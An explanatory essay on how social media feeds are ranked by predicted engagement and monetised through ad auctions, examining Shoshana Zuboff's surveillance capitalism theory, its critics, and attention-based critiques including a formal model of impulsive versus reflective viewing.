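# Surveillance capitalism and profit-driven recommendation algorithms: the critiques and what they explain about content ranking

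## How feeds are ranked and how platforms earn money

A recommendation algorithm, or ranker, is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees on a website or app, usually by predicting how that person will respond to each one. Rankers fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), and related software picks the advertisements that appear between posts. Most people pay nothing to use these services, which earn most of their money by selling advertising space. Because the largest feeds each reach more than a billion people, their ranking now concerns legislators and courts as well as engineers.

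Critics argue that platforms tune their ranking algorithms for engagement (recorded actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent) because engagement brings in revenue. They say this explains why feeds show so much hostile, compulsive or misleading material. Defenders reply that what people do is good evidence of what they want, and that a company that served its users badly would lose them.

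The criticism comes in three forms. The social theorist Shoshana Zuboff describes surveillance capitalism as an economic order that turns data on human experience into predictions of behaviour for sale. Other critics are more concerned with attention than with data, and argue that ranking systems learn from people's impulses and neglect their considered choices. Others blame market power, because a dominant platform can rank for revenue at its users' expense without losing many of them. Defenders reply that ranking gives users what they want. All of these positions make claims about the same ranking systems, which are simpler than their reputation suggests.

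### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Early social networks managed without ranking algorithms. A reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first, works well as long as the user can read all of it. By 2016 Instagram users were missing about 70% of the posts in their feeds, according to company figures in Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2023). Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, describes three ways for a post to travel. It can go to the author's subscribers, it can spread as those subscribers reshare it, or an algorithm can recommend it to people who have no connection with the author. Most feeds mix the three. TikTok's main page comes closest to being purely algorithmic, and Facebook and Instagram have been moving in that direction.

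Platforms rank posts while the user waits for the feed to load, so they don't have time to score every post. A fast, fairly crude step first selects candidates, typically a few hundred. In the code X (2026) has published for its "For You" feed, for example, one component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches posts from everyone else. For that search, a neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second network does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

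The next step is to predict engagement, which Narayanan calls the core of the algorithm. For each candidate, a model estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions. X's model covers fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, muting its author and reporting it.

The estimates are based on how similar users responded to similar posts. Similarity can be judged by who follows whom, or by age, language and location, but past behaviour counts for most because there is so much of it. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half of its twenty-second videos leaves a record of more than half a million videos. The model can learn from such records which topics are interesting, so nobody has to specify them. X reports that it has removed every hand-written feature from its ranker and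 now uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to learn relevance from users' histories. Individual predictions are still poor. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. In Narayanan's view, the models do well in the aggregate, at identifying posts that will appeal to many people and at finding the small audience for an obscure one.

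The ranker now holds several probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score(user, post) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | user, post)

Here *a* runs over the possible actions, P(a | user, post) is the predicted probability that the user will take action *a* on seeing the post, and the weight wₐ reflects how much the company values that action. Weights can be negative, as X's are for blocks, mutes and reports. Ordering posts this way, by predicted engagement, is called engagement-based ranking.

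An example with invented numbers shows how much a ranking depends on the weights. Suppose the ranker has to order two posts for one user, a neighbour's photograph of her garden and a stranger's complaint that people who cycle to work are selfish. A like has a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 2, and the company is deciding what weight to give a comment.

| | Garden photograph | Complaint about cyclists |
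|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Probability of a comment | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Probability of a share | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Score if a comment counts 1 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Score if a comment counts 5 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The garden post ranks first when the comment weight is 1, and the complaint ranks first when it is 5. The order changes at exactly 2, although the predictions stay the same. Nobody has written a rule in favour of quarrels, and whoever raised the weight may have wanted to encourage friendly conversation, but this formula counts furious and warm comments equally. Adding a term for hiding posts could reverse the result. If the user has a 1% chance of hiding the complaint and a 0.1% chance of hiding the garden post, a weight of −30 on hiding changes their scores to 0.20 and 0.29 respectively, which puts the garden post first again.

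People usually set the weights applied to the probabilities that the model learns. Facebook, for instance, once gave a reshare the same weight as thirty likes. X's published code appears to omit its weights, according to *Code of X's Algorithm Published* from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, so an outsider can read how the sum works but can't compute it.

Even the companies find it hard to know what the weights should be. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Platforms often want the weights that best keep people coming back over the long run, but testing combinations takes large, lengthy experiments, so they can try only a few. Existing usage data would be easier to use, but they give misleading results because users and sessions differ in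 unrecorded ways. The participants shared a rule of thumb that actions requiring effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to matter more for long-term use than passing ones.

Before showing the feed, the system lowers the scores of posts from authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, and it may push down posts that another model has flagged as probable spam or hate speech. It then sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. A separate module then inserts the ads, and on X it also checks that brands' ads are kept away from sensitive material.

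### How a feed earns money

Whenever someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta runs an instant auction for ad slots among the advertisers who want to reach that person. According to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, the company combines the bid, the likelihood that the user will engage with the ad, and the ad's quality and relevance into a "total value" score, so the highest bidder does not always win. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes a similar mix of bids, campaign goals and a quality score.

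Suppose one advertiser would pay $10 for a sale and has a 1% chance of making one by showing an ad to a particular user. The ad slot is worth 10 cents to that advertiser. It is worth only 4 cents to a rival who would pay $20 for a sale but has a 0.2% chance of making one. Targeting data are valuable because they help the platform estimate these chances and sell the slot to the advertiser who gains most from it. The same record of a user's behaviour helps the platform rank both posts and ads.

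Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, write advertising revenue as a product of four things, which a platform adds up over its different types of user:

ad revenue = price of ad time × ad load × time spent × number of users

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $200.97 billion for 2025, of which $196.18 billion, or 97.6%, came from advertising. The company showed 12% more ads than in the year before and charged 9% more for each, which multiplied together give the 22% growth in its advertising revenue. Advertising's share of revenue has since held steady. In the third quarter of 2026 it brought in $63.06 billion out of $64.60 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026).

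Users mind the number of ads surprisingly little. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension. It hid most of the ads for some users, and for others it replaced their ads with ones Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Ads normally made up about 13% of the feed, though this varied widely between users. Hiding 82% of them raised time on Facebook by only 6% over six weeks. Mismatched ads had a larger effect, reducing clicks on ads by a quarter of a standard deviation and, in the longer run, time on the site by 13%. This suggests that well-targeted ads help to keep users on the site as well as please advertisers. However, all the participants used desktop computers, and neither change affected how much money they would want to give up Facebook for four weeks.

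The ranking of posts can most directly affect time spent and the number of users. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Susan Li, said revenue was driven mainly by delivering "engaging experiences" and making money from that engagement. She reported that changes to ranking and products had raised views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook by 7% in one quarter, and had a larger effect on revenue than the Facebook launches of any other quarter in the past two years. Three months earlier, Meta (2025) had credited its recommendation systems with increasing time spent by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, its text-based app.

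Li's second driver included showing ads when people were more receptive. In the second half of 2025, moving ads between users and sessions for this purpose increased Facebook's revenue nearly four times as much as showing more ads did. Meta also plans to build its next ranking systems on large language models, which could infer a person's interests from what posts mean as well as from who clicked on them.

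The company wants users to come back as well as spend time in the app today. Retention means whether people keep returning over weeks or months, as distinct from what they do in one session. Suppose a change to the feed makes everyone spend 5% more time in the app but also drives away an extra 1% of users each month. Total time spent would be higher than without the change for four months, then fall below that level, ending the year about 7% lower. If the number of ads per minute and their price stayed the same, ad revenue would change by the same percentage.

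Engagement-based ranking seems to raise both time spent and retention, at least compared with a roughly chronological feed. Several platforms have kept a group of users on such a feed for long periods, and Cunningham and colleagues report that those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back, with the gap lasting for months or years. In experiments during 2020, users given a chronological feed spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because working rankers use many terms besides predicted engagement and the "chronological" feeds usually kept some quality filters.

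### Prediction target, business metric and profit

The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" can mean several different things, which critics often conflate. The model predicts the probabilities of particular actions, and the weights combine them into a score. Managers look at the results of A/B tests, which randomly assign live users to one of two versions of a product and compare the outcomes. The company as a whole aims for profit, which depends on revenue over years and on costs that do not appear in feed experiments.

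Cunningham and colleagues divide objectives more finely, into four levels. The lowest level is the ranking function itself. The second is the metrics, such as clicks, views and quality, that teams use to decide whether to launch a change, usually after a test of one or two weeks. The third is the goals that teams may have for six to twelve months, which they measure against a holdout group of users who do not receive the new features. The highest is company-wide figures such as revenue and the number of daily users. Evidence about one level does not necessarily apply to another. For example, a document that shows a heavy weight on comments establishes what the ranker favoured, but not whether the company made money from it.

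As Narayanan explains, nobody can measure how showing a user one post at one moment affects that user's loyalty next year. But the system can record within seconds whether the user clicked, and it can do this for every post in the feed. Engineers therefore train the ranker on engagement, knowing that it is a stand-in for what the company wants.

A ranking change that increases activity at first can reduce it later. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook turned off, for a random group of users, many of the ranking terms that demoted low-quality posts. The terms against clickbait and against pages that exist mainly to carry ads had the largest effects. After a month, the group was more active on most measures, with about 0.4% more views. After two years, it was less active than other users. A manager who saw only the one-month results would have had reason to remove the terms permanently.

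Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the predicted chance of a click, which rewarded misleading and sexualised thumbnails. When it switched to a combination of clicks and watch time, clicks fell at first but retention later rose. On Facebook, by contrast, sending more notifications increased use in the short run but reduced it over a year, according to Narayanan.

Longer tests can catch errors of this kind, but they are slow, and a platform makes many changes in six months, so companies reserve them for a few important decisions. Some effects can't be detected by a test of any length. An A/B test assumes that what happens to one user doesn't affect other users. If a ranking change made a country's politics nastier, the people in the comparison group would live in that country too, and the measured difference could be zero. Narayanan gives the example of a user who enjoys an app but quits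 after reading about the harm it does to other people. Comparing two feeds would not trace that loss to the ranker. Lawsuits are another cost that comes long after any launch decision. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states over teenagers' addiction to social media, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

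## Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism and its critics

Shoshana Zuboff's theory centres on the record of behaviour used for both ranking and advertising. Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, argues that companies have claimed private experience as free raw material. She set out this argument in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) and has since applied it more directly to Facebook's feed.

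### From search logs to instrumentarian power

Zuboff's history starts at Google, which in its early years kept logs of what people searched for, how long they stayed on a page and what they clicked. Engineers used the logs to improve the search engine, so users got better results in return for their data. The company sold some advertising but matched ads only to search terms, according to The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism*.

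The dot-com crash then frightened Google's investors. From about 2001 its leaders used the logs to estimate which user would click on which ad. Zuboff calls the data used this way behavioural surplus, meaning data beyond what a company needs to run or improve its service. Revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, the year Google went public and outsiders first saw the figures. In *Caveat Usor*, Zuboff calls this increase the "surveillance dividend" and argues that it raised the standard for every internet company that wanted investors. Sheryl Sandberg, who had helped to build Google's ad business, took the method to Facebook in 2008.

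In Zuboff's theory, machine learning turns the surplus into "prediction products", which are estimates of what people will do now, soon or later. Companies sell these predictions in "behavioural futures markets" to businesses that want to bet on this behaviour. Zuboff sees users as the source of the raw material, not as the customers or the product.

Zuboff's main example is the ad auction, though the language of futures makes it sound stranger than it is. The prediction product is the platform's estimate of how likely an ad is to make a sale. The platform keeps the estimate and uses it to decide which advertiser gets the place on the screen that it is selling.

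Companies that compete on the quality of their predictions need a lot of data, and then more varied data, from cars, homes and bodies as well as browsers. Zuboff argues that they eventually need to influence people's behaviour, because the easiest behaviour to predict is behaviour the company has helped to cause. A data scientist she quotes describes such methods as learning to write the music, after which "we let the music make them dance". One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around real towns looking for imaginary creatures. Restaurants and shops paid its maker, which had started inside Google, to bring players to their premises.

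Zuboff argues that surveillance capitalism produces instrumentarian power, the ability to shape what people do through digital devices for somebody else's profit. Unlike a totalitarian state, which uses terror to change what people believe, a company with this power is indifferent to their beliefs and influences their behavior through prompts, rewards, comparisons with friends and the selection of what they see. She holds that these methods work best on people who don't notice them, so she treats secrecy as a requirement of the business rather than an occasional abuse.

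### Where the ranking of content comes in

In this theory, ranking has three functions. It supplies data, because people reveal information about themselves as they scroll, pause and react. It holds their attention so that they can be shown ads. It also steers them by determining what they see next. Newspapers in 1900 also held readers' attention to sell advertising, but they did not collect data on readers or steer them in anything like the way ranking does now.

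Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, describes a cycle in which engagement allows data extraction, the data improve predictions, and the predictions bring in revenue. She describes Facebook's News Feed as the chief driver of this cycle, with a secret algorithm that uses more than 10,000 data elements to score thousands of possible posts for relevance. When Facebook rebuilt the feed in 2018, she writes, it awarded points for likes, comments, shares and other reactions, and the posts that scored highest were the most hateful, false and divisive.

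This is the closest she comes to giving a ranking formula, and the book contains less. When she wrote about the News Feed in 2022, she referred readers back to four pages of the book. She doesn't explain how changing the weights changes what people see, or distinguish engagement that gives Facebook information useful to advertisers from engagement that only fills time.

Zuboff does explain why a company might leave bad material alone. She calls this "radical indifference", meaning that the company wants people engaged but has no stake in what engages them. In *The Coup We Are Not Talking About*, an essay published soon after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, she says that asking such a company to reject content is like asking a coal mine to throw away coal because it is too dirty. As evidence, she quotes a leaked memo in which the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth defended "anything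 that allows us to connect more people more often", even if somebody died in an attack that the platform had helped to coordinate.

A ranking algorithm that ignored truth would show true and false posts in roughly the proportions in which people wrote them. Indifference to truth therefore can't explain why a feed contains a higher share of falsehood than that, unless people also engage more with falsehood. Zuboff's wording shifts between indifference and the stronger claim that falsehood is profitable. In *You Are the Object of a Secret Extraction Operation*, Zuboff (2021) says that the integrity of information "is not correlated with revenue", but a year later she writes that "corrupt information is good for business".

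For the stronger statement, Zuboff relies on research by Laura Edelson and colleagues (2021), who found that the median post from a source of misinformation drew more engagement than the median post from a reliable source. The theory of behavioural surplus gives no reason to expect this finding, which concerns what people respond to. The finding also doesn't separate the ranker's effect from what an eager audience would have done anyway. Zuboff's account of hostile feeds depends on an explanation of what people respond to, which her theory lacks and the critics who write about attention and impulse provide.

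Her second argument for indifference comes from engineering. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon founded information theory by setting aside the meaning of messages and asking only how accurately a system could transmit them. Zuboff thinks Facebook has applied this "blindness by design" to human conversation, so its machines can't tell sense from nonsense. The argument was already overstated in 2022, because platforms were using models to flag probable hate speech and clickbait. Meta's plan to build its rankers on language models weakens it further.

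The economic argument holds up better against this. Zuboff says Facebook sorts its content only to avoid political penalties or to stop users from leaving. But the wish to stop users from leaving can motivate a lot of sorting. Facebook's two-year test of switching off its demotions suggests that low-quality posts eventually reduce activity. That would give the company a financial reason to care about quality, at least if it is willing to wait for the results.

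### The experiments behind the claim about steering

Zuboff's most distinctive claim is that companies have learned to change behaviour at scale, and much of her evidence comes from two experiments at Facebook. In one, a study of voting, Facebook put a message at the top of the News Feed of about 60 million American adults on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. The message included a reminder that it was election day, a link to information about polling places, an "I Voted" button, and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 600,000 users saw the same message without the pictures, and another 600,000 saw no message. Robert Bond and colleagues then matched some six million of these users to public voting records in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012).

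The message with the pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with no message, while the message without them had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the experiment produced about 340,000 extra votes, most of them from people whose friends had seen the message.

In the other experiment, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock altered the feed itself for 689,003 users during one week in January 2012. They reported the results in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014). For some users, each post from a friend that contained a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out when the feed loaded. For others, the same applied to posts with negative words. Comparison groups lost a similar number of posts at random.

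People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The largest effect in the study was 0.02 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a random treated user would use gloomier words than a random user from the comparison group about 50.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The researchers counted words and didn't ask anyone how they felt, so some users may only have thought it tactless to post good news among their friends' complaints.

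Zuboff concludes that Facebook can use "subliminal cues" to change people's real-world behaviour and emotions without their awareness. That description doesn't fit the voting message, which was a banner at the top of the page. Users didn't know they were in an experiment, which raises a serious objection about consent, but they could see what Facebook was asking them to do. The description fits the contagion study better, because users couldn't see which posts were missing.

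Both studies also leave out the most important part of Zuboff's theory, which is that companies can steer people because they know so much about them. Bond and colleagues showed everyone in a group the same kind of message, and Kramer and colleagues removed posts based on word counts and random selection. Neither team used user profiles to choose the treatment. The experiments show that a platform can shift behaviour a little by changing what it displays, but not that behavioural surplus makes the shift any larger.

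Small effects can still matter. If a company sent its voting reminder only to one party's supporters, a few hundred thousand votes could decide a close election, and people outside the company might never find out. A feed also influences people for years, while the experiment by Kramer and colleagues lasted a week. Zuboff adds that Facebook's computing power has grown enormously since then and that public anger taught the company to keep its research secret. This may be so, but secrecy isn't evidence that the hidden effects are large. Later experiments that changed people's whole feeds for weeks or months are a better guide to accumulated influence than either of these earlier experiments.

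Her other main case is the 2016 American presidential election. According to a Channel 4 News investigation that Zuboff draws on, Donald Trump's campaign used Facebook's advertising tools to discourage some groups from voting, and had 3.5 million Black citizens on its list for "deterrence". She believes that this kind of targeting tipped the election. Black turnout fell sharply from 2012, when Barack Obama was on the ballot. But by the figures she cites, it fell by 5.3 percentage points in swing states, where the campaign concentrated its effort, and by 4.3 points elsewhere. Even if the campaign caused the whole difference, that would account for less than a fifth of the fall in swing states.

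She also cites a precinct in Milwaukee where only 206 of the 636 people on the deterrence list voted. The campaign had chosen those people using detailed data on their habits and attitudes, so they may have been unlikely to vote anyway. Even if the campaign's ads lowered turnout, the case is weak evidence about the ranking of ordinary posts, because the campaign paid for its ads to be shown.

### What the critics dispute

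The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow argued in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff had believed the industry's sales talk about its power to persuade. He said advertising companies claim they can control minds because clients will pay for that. He attributed most of their success to showing products such as refrigerators to people who already want them, letting advertisers lie, and owning the places where everybody has to look. He added that persuasive tricks stop working as people get used to them.

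Zuboff's discussion of the Trump campaign is open to this objection. Her evidence for the power of Facebook's tools includes statements by Brad Parscale, who ran the digital campaign, and Bosworth, who called it the "single best digital ad campaign I've ever seen". Parscale had an interest in promoting his own skill, and Bosworth was an executive at Facebook, which had sold Parscale the ads.

Zuboff's best reply to her critics is a more modest version of her claim. A business can profit from influence without mind control. A prompt that changes what 1% of customers do is worth selling if it costs almost nothing to show to a hundred million people. The people it moves have still lost something if they never had the chance to notice. This version keeps her moral complaint but drops the claim that companies can control whole populations remotely, which her evidence doesn't support.

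In a long review of Zuboff's book in New Left Review, Rob Lucas criticised its economics. He found it awkward to speak of stealing or using up data, because people's behaviour is still their own after someone has spied on them and recorded it. And if data are never used up, it makes little sense to call any of them a surplus. The same click can improve both a search engine and an ad. This is a difficulty for a theory of feeds, where platforms use the same click history to rank posts and to price the ad slots between them.

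Zuboff can keep her distinction without treating surplus as a quantity. Surplus would then mean data that a company uses for a purpose the user didn't choose, even if the data also has other uses. Her later essays move in this direction. In *Caveat Usor* she writes less about stolen material and more about "epistemic rights", above all the right to decide who may know something about oneself. Someone who copies a diary takes that decision away from its owner, even though the owner still has the diary. But "surplus" would no longer measure an amount, and a theory of accumulation has to identify what is being accumulated.

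Lucas also doubted that companies seek certainty. Suppose a woman has $100 left to spend this month, and a platform guarantees one shop that she will buy a $100 coat and another that she will buy $100 boots. One of the guarantees must fail. A platform does better with forecasts that are just good enough to keep several advertisers bidding for the same customer. Lucas suggested that attention economics, which treats people's attention as a scarce good that companies compete for, might be a more useful approach.

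Lucas's last economic point was about scale. Advertising is a cost to the companies that buy it, so the profits of Google and Facebook depend on those of other companies, and the two can hardly be driving capitalism as a whole. Zuboff replies that the model has spread well beyond advertising. Insurers price policies by how people drive, and in 2018 the head of Ford talked about earning money from the data of 100 million people in its vehicles. Lucas's description still holds for the companies that run the largest feeds, however, since they get almost all their revenue from advertising.

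Critics on the left object that Zuboff excuses capitalism itself. In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, the writer Evgeny Morozov (2019) complained that she emphasised surveillance and neglected capitalism. Zuboff writes as if an earlier capitalism rested on a fair bargain between companies and the public, which Google then broke. Morozov argues that capitalist companies have always taken whatever they can turn into profit, so a theory that treats this as a distortion of capitalism leaves ordinary capitalism uncriticised.

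Some historical evidence supports his argument. The historian Kenneth Lipartito notes that scholars of surveillance have faulted Zuboff for ignoring the long use of surveillance within capitalism and for relying on earlier work without engaging with it. Lucas gives the example of TRW, an American aerospace and electronics firm that gathered data on tens of millions of consumers in the 1970s to sell to lenders.

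Even the name was in use before Zuboff's book. John Bellamy Foster and Robert McChesney published an essay called *Surveillance Capitalism* in the Marxist journal *Monthly Review* in 2014. They argued that the American economy after 1945 produced more than it could profitably sell and came to depend on advertising, military spending and later finance to absorb the excess. Each gave somebody a reason to watch the population. Their account gives a large role to the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Zuboff discusses how the attacks of September 2001 made the US government keen on private data collection, but the state remains secondary in her account, as Lucas also complained.

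Zuboff's defence is that a specific fault is easier to correct than a whole economic system. She compares the present to the industrial age before laws on child labour, wages and safety. Legislatures passed those laws without abolishing capitalism, and she wants them to legislate against the secret extraction of data in the same way. Her defence is good if data extraction causes the harm, but weaker if feeds are hostile because hostility holds attention, since publishers used scandal and outrage to sell papers long before they could track readers.

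Defenders of the industry say the bargain is fair because people get search, maps and a way to keep up with their friends in exchange for data that would be of little use to them. Zuboff answers that most people never agreed to it. She cites a 2015 survey in which 91% of respondents rejected the idea that a discount was a fair exchange for collecting their information "without my knowing". That result depends heavily on the wording. When the question was about better service, 55% objected, and a large minority did not. Facebook users also seem to get some benefit from targeting, since those who saw ads chosen for somebody else spent less time on the site.

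A bargain that nobody can refuse is also hard to call fair. *Putting the 'Capitalism' in 'Surveillance Capitalism'* (Current Affairs, 2021) describes depending on Google at work and in education and seeing no way to leave. It argues that calling this "convenience" denies people's autonomy and consent. This is a strong reply, but it mostly objects to the lack of alternatives. If there were a good rival that collected less data, staying with Google would be closer to a choice.

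### What the theory predicts about ranking

Ranking by engagement is not evidence for Zuboff's theory of surveillance capitalism over explanations based on attention or market power. A platform that knew nothing about any individual could still rank posts by their general popularity, and would still earn more if people stayed longer. Behavioural data mainly help platforms charge more for ads, although they also help keep people on the platform. A test of Zuboff's theory has to look for things that it predicts and the other explanations do not.

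Whether a company wants attention or behavioural surplus affects what its ranker should favour. Suppose two videos each hold the average viewer for thirty seconds. Everyone enjoys the first, about a dog on a skateboard, while the second, about choosing a pram, divides people who are expecting a baby from people who are not. The videos are equally good for a company that only wants attention, but one that wants behavioural surplus should prefer the pram video, because it learns more from the response. X's published code gives no sign of such a preference, since none of the actions its ranker predicts is a measure of what the company would learn about the user. But X is only one platform, and a heavy weight on comments could have a similar effect even if nobody described it as a way to learn about users.

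A feed that only captures attention will make people use it more. If it also steers their behavior, as Zuboff describes, it should make them easier to predict and change what they buy and do elsewhere in ways that suit the paying customers. Platforms that have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds could check whether their other users have become more predictable, after accounting for the extra data that heavier use produces.

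Zuboff also expects little from competition. Zuboff writes that breaking up the largest companies may be valuable in some cases but would not change "the underlying economic operations". Each smaller company would need data as much as the original did, and might pursue it more aggressively. Those who blame market power expect competition to help, because users could leave a feed that served them badly.

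Zuboff's theory and the attention theory differ most sharply over data. Zuboff's proposed remedy aims for "no targeting", and a complete ban on collecting behavioural data would change the feed because the ranker would have little to learn from. A narrower rule would be a better test of the two theories. Suppose a law let platforms use people's histories to rank posts but not to choose or price ads. The surveillance dividend would shrink, and on Zuboff's theory so would the pressure to keep people reacting. On the attention theory, the pressure would remain because the platform would still be selling people's time. It might even increase, since a company that earned less from each minute could try to make up the loss by keeping people on the platform longer.

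## The argument that feeds reward impulse over considered choice

Another group of critics starts by asking why hostile or compulsive posts hold people's attention, which Zuboff's theory doesn't explain. They argue that platforms funded by advertising sell their users' attention, and that attention is easiest to hold through impulse, such as the reflex to look at a fight or watch one more video. A ranker that learns from behaviour therefore learns people's weaknesses along with their interests, even if nobody at the company intends it to.

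### From Simon to Haugen

The argument's premise dates back to at least 1971, when the economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Simon was thinking of organisations whose staff received more reports than they could read, and he wanted systems that would take in more information than they put out. A ranker that picks fifty posts from several thousand does this, but Simon's essay wasn't about filters that earn money from someone other than the reader.

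In *The Attention Merchants* (2016), the legal scholar Tim Wu focused on businesses funded by advertising. His history begins with the *New York Sun*, which from 1833 sold for a penny and made its profit by reselling its readers' attention to advertisers. Wu argued that competition pushes such businesses towards lurid material because it captures attention that people give automatically rather than on purpose. A ranking algorithm can measure what catches each reader's attention, which an editor has to guess.

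Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, applied the argument to app design. He compared checking a phone to pulling the lever of a slot machine, where uncertainty about the reward keeps people pulling. He also described a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", in which any company that gives up such methods loses its users' time to competitors that still use them. On this view, a well-meaning manager can't fix the problem alone.

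Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had copied internal documents, made this argument to the US Senate in October 2021. In the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), she says Facebook knew that content provoking an extreme reaction was more likely to get a click, a comment or a reshare. She also says that people spend more time on the platform when computers choose the content, and that the company then makes more money.

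Haugen also said that Facebook shows users a friend's post partly so that they will like it, because the like gives the friend "little hits of dopamine" and the friend then posts more. If so, the ranking uses one user's attention to get another to produce more posts. She described an organisation in which "the metrics make the decision", and did not accuse the company of setting out to do harm. Her testimony is one former employee's reading of the company's research, so its weight depends on the documents behind it.

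### What a ranker takes a click to mean

Revealed preferences are what people's actions suggest they want, and stated preferences are what they say they want. The two can differ, as when a woman says she wants less celebrity gossip in her feed and then watches four gossip videos in a row.

The ranker's training data show that she finished four videos, but not what she said or how she felt afterwards. A model trained to predict viewing becomes more accurate by predicting a fifth view, so the feed offers her a fifth video. Training on clicks and viewing time treats every action as evidence of what the user wants, so it doesn't distinguish impulses from considered preferences.

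Random mistakes would mostly cancel out over millions of users, but *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that these mistakes are biased in one direction, because behavioural data collected in bulk over-represent fast, emotional reactions. This is plausible because someone scrolling makes hundreds of small choices in an hour and deliberates over few of them, while the considered decision to delete the app happens once. Rankers have some protection against this bias, such as the negative weights that X puts on muting and reporting. But these signals capture only annoyance that users act on at the time, and people who later regret an evening spent scrolling usually haven't muted anybody.

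### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) turned the argument into a mathematical model. They assume a platform that wants its users to be happy but can see only what they do. The platform is like a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been right if it had held salad.

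The user in the model has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. Only the reflective self's gains and losses count as value to the user. Suppose the items are videos. While the reflective self is interested, each video gives it an average value of v but takes time that would be worth W if the user did something else. After each video, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average.

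The impulsive self gets in the way of stopping. With probability p, a video appeals to it so strongly that it goes straight on to the next one before the reflective self can object. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". Once the reflective self has had enough, the user still can't leave until a video fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) videos on average. Each of these costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts of the session together gives:

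videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows all this in advance when it decides whether to open the app, and it stays away if the expected value of opening it is negative.

Take an invented case in which a video is worth 2 to an interested user and the alternative is worth 1.

| Moreishness (p) | Chance of still wanting more (q) | Videos watched | Value to the user |
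|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

As the videos become more moreish, the session doubles from five videos to ten and its value to the user falls from 5 to 0. If the videos become any more moreish, the user quits, and the company loses its heaviest viewer without warning. In the last row, the user also watches ten videos, but because the videos stay interesting for longer, and the session is worth 10. A company that looked only at session length couldn't tell these two feeds apart, and both would pass an A/B test on viewing time.

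Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the feed with the longest sessions is always worth exactly zero to the user. Some moreishness can benefit the user if more moreish videos are also more valuable. Suppose a video with moreishness p is worth 2 + p instead of 2. As p increases, the session's value rises from 5 to about 6.5 when p is 0.55, then falls to zero when p is about 0.9 and the user is watching more than fourteen videos. A platform that maximizes viewing time will therefore go well past the point that is best for this user.

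Viewing time can also be a poor measure of how much users benefit when nobody is acting on impulse. A series of six videos may explain a repair that one short video could cover, and a user who needs the repair will watch them all. In this model, engagement is a safe guide if nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is roughly equal in value.

Real companies also track retention, which limits the damage but doesn't remove it. Suppose the example also includes an equal number of people with better things to do, whose alternative is worth 1.5 and who quit once moreishness passes about 0.63. A company that wanted the most total viewing from both groups would stop at that level, with everyone watching 6.7 videos, because going on to ten would lose half the audience. The first group would then get a value of 3.3 from each session, compared with 5 from a feed with no moreishness, and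 the second group would get nothing.

The platform in this model sells no advertising. A public broadcaster that trained its ranker on viewing time would make the same mistake, so advertising can't be the whole cause. Advertising may explain why a company would be slow to correct the mistake, since the unwanted videos also carry ads.

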